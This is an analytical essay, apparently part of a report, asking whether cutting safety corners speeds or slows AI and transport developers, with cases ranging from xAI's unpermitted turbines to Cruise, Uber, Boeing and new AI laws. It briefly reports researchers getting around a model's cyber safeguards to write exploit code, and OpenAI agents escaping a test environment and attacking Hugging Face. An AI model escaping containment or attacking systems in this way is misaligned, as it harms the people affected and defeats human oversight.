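In 2024 xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. The company says this took 122 days. The local grid could not supply enough electricity for the data centre's 100,000 chips, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air pollution permits. It argued that turbines on site for less than a year were exempt.

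Environmental lawyers, who disputed the exemption, counted 35 turbines on the site in spring 2025. xAI had applied in January for a permit to run 15. The county health department granted it on 2 July, two weeks after the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue.

The permit took nearly six months from application to approval. Waiting for the grid would have taken around eight months, since the data centre had started up by September 2024 and the substation that could supply the first phase of Colossus opened in May 2025. So the turbines gave xAI full power perhaps six to eight months sooner. The gain was smaller if the company could have run some of the chips on the electricity it already had, or applied for the permit while it was building.

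xAI used the time it saved to develop a frontier model, Grok 3. It trained the model at Colossus and released it in February 2025, before it had either the permit or the full grid connection. Waiting for either one would probably have delayed the release by months.

The company used the same approach for Colossus 2, its next data centre in Memphis. It bought the site in March 2025, and in January 2026 Elon Musk announced that the centre was operating. Its turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. According to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026), the NAACP alleges that the turbines lack permits and do not meet emissions limits. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided that temporary turbines did not need permits.

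The NAACP wants a court to stop the turbines until xAI has the permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of 30 turbines as one violation for a whole year, the maximum penalty would be about $1.4 billion, or roughly 16 days of the AI segment's capital spending at its early 2026 rate. An order to stop the turbines would threaten xAI's next model more than the penalties would.

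On 15 June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the data centre was vital to the economy and the military, and that enforcing federal law was the government's job. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reported the request and these arguments the next day, though Cook and Chan later dated the request to July. A Defense Department official told the court that American forces had used Grok to help strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) identifies the conflict as the Iran war.

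Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it. She wrote that the law lets citizens sue unless officials are already pursuing their own case in court, and the Environmental Protection Agency had not brought one. Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the government could end the suit. Moltzen reports that, as of late October, Brown had not decided whether the turbines needed permits. She also had not ruled on the NAACP's request for an immediate halt.

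xAI had therefore gained months and, as far as the public record shows, lost no computing time in the six months after the NAACP sued. A court could still reverse this. Shutting the turbines down for six months would cancel most or all of the time saved in Memphis, unless xAI found other power or moved the work to another data centre. But the military's reliance on Grok gives the government a reason to oppose a shutdown, and xAI might not have had that protection if it had built more slowly.

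### Late launches in the European Union

Some developers hold a product back from the EU until they think it complies with European law, or until a regulator stops objecting. They lose sales there, even though nobody has banned the product.

| Product | First public launch | EU launch | Gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | US and Britain, 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 16 weeks | Privacy law |
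| Anthropic's Claude website | US and Britain, 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 10 months | None clearly stated |
| Meta AI | US, 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | Almost 18 months | Privacy law, according to Meta |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | US, 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | US, 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 12 weeks | None clearly stated |

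In May 2023, Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to 180 countries. It left out the EU, where it planned to launch in June. The Irish regulator objected that it had not seen an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch until July, after it had answered the regulator's questions and added ways for users to control their data.

Meta's explanation is less convincing. In June 2024 it said it could not launch Meta AI in Europe without training on European posts, but nine months later it launched a text-only version there with a model it had not trained on those posts. Privacy rules may still have made the company cautious, but the training pause did not make a launch impossible.

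Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires it to let other companies' products work with its own. It argued that complying could weaken users' privacy and security. The update that brought the features to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so Apple might have waited for part of those five months anyway.

OpenAI lost much less access to European users with ChatGPT than Google did with Bard, which is evidence against the idea that caution is faster. Google kept Bard out of the whole EU for nine weeks after opening it to most of the world. OpenAI launched ChatGPT everywhere, dealt with privacy law afterwards, and lost four weeks in Italy.

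None of these gaps shows that a developer finished a model late. Google was selling and improving its models elsewhere while Bard's launch was delayed, and in December 2023 it announced Gemini, a new generation of models. In 2024 Meta went further by declining to license its new image-reading Llama models to companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. It still built the models and released them to everyone else.

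### Two models the US government held back

The strongest counterexamples come from the United States. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

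Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

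The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models.

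Whether Anthropic cut a corner is disputed. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, and outside and internal testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic also found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same attack code.

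This is the company's own defence, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing its position, and a person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had approved Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More safety work might have blocked the Amazon researchers' method, but Anthropic had already done a lot of it, so the order is poor evidence that shortcuts cause delays.

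The order could have slowed Anthropic's research in a way that a ban on sales would not. Its engineers use Claude for much of their coding, and those from abroad lost access to the company's best model. Technical staff also met officials during the first weekend of the dispute, and others trained a new filter to block the method. To resolve the matter, Anthropic made commitments that will outlast the 19 days. It promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work beside government testers and a "significant" share of computing power for joint research.

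Even so, the next version was not obviously late. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5. The company had not published a target date, so a delay of a week or two could have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI had met a similar obstacle in late June, but before its launch. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to trusted partners at first. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. The Commerce Department cleared the model for public release after the department's AI testing centre ran more tests, according to The Decoder's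 *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*, and OpenAI released it on 9 July.

The public therefore waited 13 days. The government was concerned about what the model could do, not about a test OpenAI had skipped. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company reported using more than 700,000 chip-hours for automated attempts to break its safeguards. It objected to the restriction, saying such a process should not become the "long-term default".

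Both interventions delayed finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI lost sales and user feedback, but they could start training their next models in the meantime. Developers could also keep training during the review that President Trump established by executive order on 2 June, which would likewise delay only finished models. Under the order, developers may submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days of government vetting before release. The order described this process as voluntary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). In July, though, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, in a story that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved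 releases.

### What Congress could add

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how early the government could step in.

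The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, days after news that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. In a press release from Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited that escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The revised version lets the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might struggle to know beforehand which tests would keep its model on the market.

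Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, it is the closest to drug approval rules, under which a company that cuts corners delays the release of its own drug. California can already stop a robotaxi company from operating by suspending its permit, but no American regulator issues a comparable permit for language models.

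Of the three, Transformer describes only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, as reaching development itself. It would let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, which could mean slowing or interrupting training. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a skipped test months before the public saw any harm. Schiff had praised a similar idea, independent monitors, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

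Other bills would give the government narrower or overlapping powers. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft could therefore weaken backlash from the states while adding to it at the federal level.

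Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not affect developers until the summer of 2028. Until then, the government would have to rely on the powers it used in June 2026. Anthropic said at the time that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

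## When has backlash stopped a whole programme?

Backlash has stopped several programmes for most of a year or longer in transport, where developers need official permission to carry people or use public roads. Two cases, General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, involve AI that drives cars. The third, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, did not involve AI, but investigators documented the pressure on its developers in unusual detail.

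### The Cruise collision

Cruise began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver in September 2021 and started charging them in June 2022. Its main rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, did not get state approval to charge for driverless rides there until August 2023. Cruise was therefore about 14 months ahead in that city, although Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020.

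On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the lights. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. The car's software mislabelled the event as a side collision (Fortune, 2024) and did not detect that she was under the car. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

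More testing might have exposed the fault that made the car move again. That November, The New York Times reported that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. But in their orders against Cruise, regulators did not identify any test the company had skipped, so the backlash is easier to connect to what Cruise did after the collision than to haste before it.

### What Cruise told the regulators

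Cruise and General Motors (GM) hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. The lawyers found that an engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company began briefing officials a few hours later.

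Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In a fourth meeting, with the city's police, fire and transport departments, the video played properly and officials asked about the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident. They showed journalists a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and kept showing it after they learned what happened next.

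The other state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gave a different account of its meeting. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full recording on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and did not interview the officials.

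The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, received the full video within a day. But Cruise omitted the dragging from its written reports of 3 and 11 October and did not describe it until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead. That November, Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission probably deserves more weight than the lawyers' conclusion, because they were working for Cruise and its owner. But a company may also accept such a charge to avoid a trial.

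### From suspension to closure

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department could act immediately and a suspension had no set length.

Under the order, Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver, an employee who can take over. The company went further than the DMV required, halting driverless operations nationwide within days and stopping supervised driving too in mid-November. Newsday reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and in December the company laid off 24 percent of its staff. Eleven employees who had been involved in briefing regulators also left.

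The fines were tiny compared with Cruise's spending. Cruise paid $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under the criminal settlement. It used $2.2 billion in operating cash in 2024, according to General Motors' *Form 10-K*, so the three payments together equalled about eight hours of that year's cash use.

Cruise returned to the road in spring 2024 with people at the wheel, but it never resumed driverless rides for the public. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and move the technology into cars for private owners. That was 413 days after the suspension, about as long as Cruise's head start over Waymo in San Francisco.

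### Crash, concealment or cost?

An earlier accident suggests roughly how regulators would have responded to the crash if Cruise had been open about it. In August 2023 one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, injuring a passenger. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet there during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. The October crash was much worse, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been open. But Cruise had a software fix ready about five weeks later, which suggests that the crash alone would have kept the cars off the road for weeks or a few months.

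The concealment probably made the halt much longer. All three penalties were for incomplete or false reporting, not for hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise could correct its software in weeks, but it also had to replace its leaders and persuade several agencies to trust its reports again. Even a year later, NHTSA required two years of regular reports and meetings.

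The cost of the programme was a problem before either of these. Cruise used $1.8 billion of operating cash in 2022, and by December 2024 GM had spent nearly $10 billion on it since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the decision to stop funding Cruise to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Leaving cost comparatively little, with $0.5 billion in charges that quarter, according to General Motors' *GM releases full-year and fourth-quarter 2024 results and 2025 guidance* (2025).

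GM did not mention the crash, but it had little reason to, so other carmakers' decisions are better evidence for its explanation. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022, although no regulator had suspended it. After GM's announcement, Tesla was the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*).

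Still, GM had kept paying for Cruise for two years after Argo closed, and Cruise's competitors had pulled ahead partly because its cars were off the road. Without the suspension, GM would probably have continued for at least another year or two. As with Character.AI's bankruptcy, backlash seems to have hastened an end that high costs already made likely.

### Did caution put Waymo ahead?

Waymo kept its permits and grew quickly. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh, a journalist at Sherwood News. Growth seems to have slowed since. Waymo (2025) expected to reach one million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in November 2026 it was still reporting "over half a million", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

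Waymo may have grown somewhat more than the vague figure shows. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, though its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. By early November it had about 4,000 cars in 14 cities, according to Sacra, which researches private companies.

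Caution is one explanation for Waymo's lead. Its researchers found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers. The company has also been more open than Cruise was. When one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day. The agency opened an investigation, and the service kept running.

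However, a low crash rate may reflect better technology as much as caution, and Waymo has not always been careful enough. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars could pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo kept expanding during that time, and NHTSA did not stop it.

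Google's earlier start doesn't explain the lead well. Google began its project in 2009, four years before Cruise's founders began theirs, yet Cruise was the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

Funding explains more than backlash does about which self-driving programmes survived. Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026), more than GM had spent on Cruise in over eight years. By Sacra's figures, Waymo is valued at $126 billion, about 355 times its estimated annual revenue, so it depends on investors who are willing to wait for returns. Argo had no accident comparable to Cruise's, but it closed when its owners stopped funding it.

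Being careful and open with regulators probably helped Waymo keep its permits, and Alphabet's money let it operate at a loss long enough to benefit. The comparison supports a limited version of the claim that caution is faster. Caution can protect a developer from a sudden halt, but the developer also needs patient investors to last long enough to overtake a faster rival.

### Uber's nine months

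Uber had tried to avoid regulators before its fatal crash. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with safety drivers but without the state's testing permit. California cancelled the cars' registrations within a week. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which did not require such a permit.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the data on her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms,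 and switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, published its conclusions in November 2019. It named the probable cause as the safety driver's distraction by a television show she was watching on her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

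One of Uber's shortcuts was to go from two employees in each test car to one, about five months before the crash. If it used the spare employees to run twice as many cars, it could have done ten months of test driving in five, a gain of roughly five months at most. The true gain was probably much smaller, since Uber also needed more cars and engineers to use the data.

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there a week later, and the company closed its Arizona operation in May, laying off about 300 people. It resumed self-driving tests on public roads in Pittsburgh on 20 December, after nine months, with two employees in each car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Even on the most generous estimate of the development time it had saved, Uber lost about four months more than that.

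The crash did not end the programme. In April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber gave the unit up only in December 2020, when it agreed to transfer it to Aurora, another self-driving company, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The unit had been losing around half a billion dollars a year, and the pandemic had cut deeply into Uber's taxi business. The lost months may have made the unit less valuable, but money seems to have been the main reason for giving it up, as it was at GM.

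### Boeing's twenty months

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with engines that used much less fuel. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, but within weeks of the order it decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. It delivered the first 737 MAX in May 2017, about 16 months after the first A320neo was delivered.

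The new engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much stronger but still let it act on a single sensor. It also persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In September 2020, a US House committee described the pressure behind these choices. Boeing had kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required simulator training. Describing MCAS as a major new system could have triggered that requirement.

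On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly force down the nose of a Lion Air MAX until it crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite data showed how similar the two flights had been.

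The American grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months, until 18 November 2020. By January 2020 Boeing had estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, or about 67 days of its 2018 revenue, mainly from compensating airlines and slower production. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, admitting that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Much of the settlement went to airlines, so the two figures partly overlap.

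The work Boeing skipped would probably have taken about six months. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing began updating the MCAS software to compare two sensors and expected to finish by April 2019. Doing this work before certification would have delayed the MAX by six months at most, and perhaps not at all if engineers had done it alongside other tests. Boeing therefore lost at least 14 months more than it saved.

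Fitting new engines to an old plane was a separate decision, and it may still have been faster than designing a new airliner, which would probably not have entered service before 2019 or 2020. Boeing had delivered 387 MAXs before the grounding. It kept the programme afterwards because it had thousands of orders and no other plane to fill them.

### Could the same happen to an AI model?

Four conditions might explain why these halts were so long, but the cases do not share all of them.

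| Condition | Cruise | Uber | Boeing 737 MAX | General-purpose AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that officials can withdraw at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly for releases, no for training |
| Visible deaths | No; one serious injury | One | 346 | Yes, in lawsuits that developers contest |
| Clear causal link | Yes, on video | Yes, in the car's data | Yes, after the second crash | Disputed for chatbots, clearer for agents |
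| Concealment from a regulator | Yes | None that the NTSB identified | Yes | Not established |

Whether backlash stops a whole programme seems to depend most on whether the programme needs permission to operate. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, needed no permit, so officials had none to suspend. In April 2024 NHTSA reported finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had misused the system in foreseeable ways. Tesla recalled about two million cars, mostly by sending them new software, but it never had to stop selling Autopilot or developing it.

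A suspended permit also hurts a robotaxi company more than it would hurt a language model developer. Robotaxi companies test their next software on public roads, so losing access to the roads slows development as well as sales. A language model developer trains its next model in a data centre and needs no permit for the model itself. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force a finished model, Anthropic's Fable 5, offline within days. Congress is considering a bill that would require approval before release, but neither the bill nor such export controls would stop developers from training new models.

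Backlash can stop a whole programme even when nobody has died, and a death does not guarantee that it will. Cruise lost its permits over an injury, while OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o for months after the Raines sued over their son's death.

Evidence of causation is weaker for chatbots than for vehicles. Cameras and flight recorders recorded what the machines did, even in the Cruise and Uber cases, where human drivers were also at fault. A chat log records what a model wrote to someone who later died, but a court must still decide whether those messages caused the death. AI agents are closer to vehicles because they act directly. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no user's decision came between their actions and the harm. California had no permit to suspend, so it filed a lawsuit, which may take years.

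Concealing an incident can only become an offence if the developer has a duty to report it. Cruise got into trouble over its written reports because NHTSA then required robotaxi companies to describe serious crashes within a day. AI developers have recently gained similar duties. Since January 2026, California has required the largest ones to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. In October, the White House ordered frontier developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their agents.

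A developer that hid such an incident would come closest to repeating Cruise's mistake. Officials could fine or sue it, but to take its model offline quickly they would need something like the export controls they used in June.

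## Does the cost fall on the careless developer or on everyone?

Cruise's suspension delayed only Cruise, so Waymo gained on it every week. But a scandal at one company may lead to a law for the whole industry, and officials sometimes protect a careless company or penalise a cautious one.

### Who loses the three months?

Suppose two developers are equally far along until one skips three months of safety work and pulls three months ahead. Whether it keeps that lead depends on the relative delay, which is how much more time it loses than its rival. The figures in this table are invented.

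| What officials do | Careless developer loses | Careful developer loses | Relative delay | Careless developer's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law that slows every developer | 3 months | 3 months | 0 | 3 months ahead |
| Require the work that the careful developer has already done | 3 months | 0 | 3 months | Level |
| Stop only the careless developer | 5 months | 0 | 5 months | 2 months behind |
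| Penalise only the careful developer | 0 | 2 months | −2 months | 5 months ahead |

If a law requires every developer to do the safety work that a careless one skipped, the careless developer loses the time it saved but ends up no worse off than a careful one. Until the law takes effect, the careless developer can use its lead to win customers and investors. It falls behind only if the law delays it by more time than it saved, which rarely happens under a general law unless adding safeguards to a finished product takes longer than building them in from the start.

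How far a developer falls behind also depends on which rival it is compared with. An American law that delayed every American developer by three months would not change their order, but it would let Chinese developers gain three months on all of them, including the careful ones.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race and finds that when the prize is close, teams that ignore safety are bound to win. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds penalties. In its model, careful teams move at speed 1 and reckless teams at a higher speed, s. A reckless winner loses everything with probability p. When p is above 1 − 1/s, the group does better if everyone is careful. But teams that copy whoever is doing best tend towards caution only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If reckless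 teams are 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between the two thresholds, recklessness spreads even though it makes the group worse off.

In the 2020 model, a careful team can slow a reckless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, but doing so also slows the careful team. Such penalties generally work best when they slow the reckless team much more than the careful one, though they can also work when they slow both equally. If the penalty stops both teams, the reckless one never reaches the prize. Careful teams that race each other are unaffected. An industry-wide law lacks this advantage because it slows careful developers even when no careless one is in the race.

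Han and colleagues also found that strong penalties can hold back useful progress when a disaster is unlikely. The penalties in their model come from competitors, so it cannot show how AI companies respond to governments.

Delaying all developers equally may also encourage more shortcuts. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players considered both their opponent's last move and who was ahead. A careful developer that sees a careless rival keep its lead may copy that rival.

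### Europe's ban on undressing tools

The EU's response to the Grok scandal included a ban that applies to everyone, not only to Grok's developer. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that create realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. It also bans systems that create child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

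The scandal very probably caused the ban. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the AI Act did not include it. Legislators added it after Grok's images spread, and Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) explains that the same package postponed other obligations under the Act, so it may have helped some companies more than it delayed them.

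The ban covers apps made for undressing people, but it also requires providers of other AI systems to have adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A developer that already blocks these requests and checks the images its system generates should need to do little more than test and keep records. A developer without filters has to build them, which might take weeks.

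Even fairly careful companies may have had gaps to close. In late 2025, users also got Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Such pictures may fall outside the ban, which covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, but they suggest the filters were imperfect.

The ban mostly requires xAI to do work that a careful developer would have done before releasing Grok's image editing. It cannot punish the company for images that Grok made eleven months before the ban took effect. A fine under the older Digital Services Act would fall on X alone. Vergnolle asks whether Europe should have enforced its existing rules before adding new ones. If the aim is to make careless development slower than careful development, the older law is better suited, but the Commission's investigation of X is still open.

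### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York and California were the first states to regulate companion chatbots specifically. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI, campaigned for the California bill.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | At the start, and every three hours in a continuing conversation | Where a reasonable person might otherwise be misled |
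| Suicide and self-harm | A procedure for detecting warning signs and referring the user to crisis services | A published procedure for preventing harmful content and referring the user to crisis services |
| Extra rules for users known to be minors | None | Break reminders every three hours, and measures against sexually explicit images |
| Enforcement | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation |

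From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year on their crisis referrals.

Most of these requirements are cheap to meet for a company with a working chatbot. A reminder every three hours needs a timer and a message. Detecting suicidal thoughts in a long conversation is harder, but both laws require a procedure and neither sets an accuracy target. Neither law requires a company to retrain a model, so they seem unlikely to delay frontier development by more than days.

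The companies that families had sued were among the best prepared for these laws. By the end of 2024, Character.AI had added crisis referrals and a notice after an hour's use, and OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. A small company that had harmed nobody might have had to build these features from scratch. The laws are cheaper to obey for firms that took care early, but also for firms that took care only after a lawsuit.

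California also considered a much harsher rule. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. No developer could easily have promised that its chatbot met this standard, so careful companies would have lost their young users as well as careless ones.

### Why defendants ask for rules for all

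When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, a spokesman said the company wanted to work with them on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". The safety measures Meta accepted in its settlement with the states did not bind other companies, and Levy reports that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

Both requests may be sincere. A teenager whom Instagram restricts can move to another app, so a rule for one company protects fewer children than a rule for all. But each request also suits the company making it, because a defendant that cannot avoid a remedy is better off if its rivals face it too. If OpenAI alone had to spend two months rebuilding ChatGPT's safeguards, its rivals would gain two months on it, but it would lose no ground if a rule delayed everyone equally.

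Whether the rule is unfair to rivals depends on which safeguards they already had. If they already met its requirements, they would lose almost nothing, and OpenAI would only be catching up. If the rule required more than any company had done, even careful rivals would face new compliance costs because of a scandal they had avoided.

### How much did Three Mile Island slow nuclear power?

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The essay *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* describes the accident as a case of the public successfully demanding regulation, and says most estimates found the damage relatively minor. According to a common account, this accident at one company's plant ended the growth of American nuclear power.

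The growth had mostly ended before the accident. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. General Electric had sold none since 1975. Safety and environmental concerns had also lengthened the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve around the time of the accident. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* lists other problems of the early 1970s: lower forecasts of electricity demand, difficulty raising money, obstacles to state approval and competition from coal.

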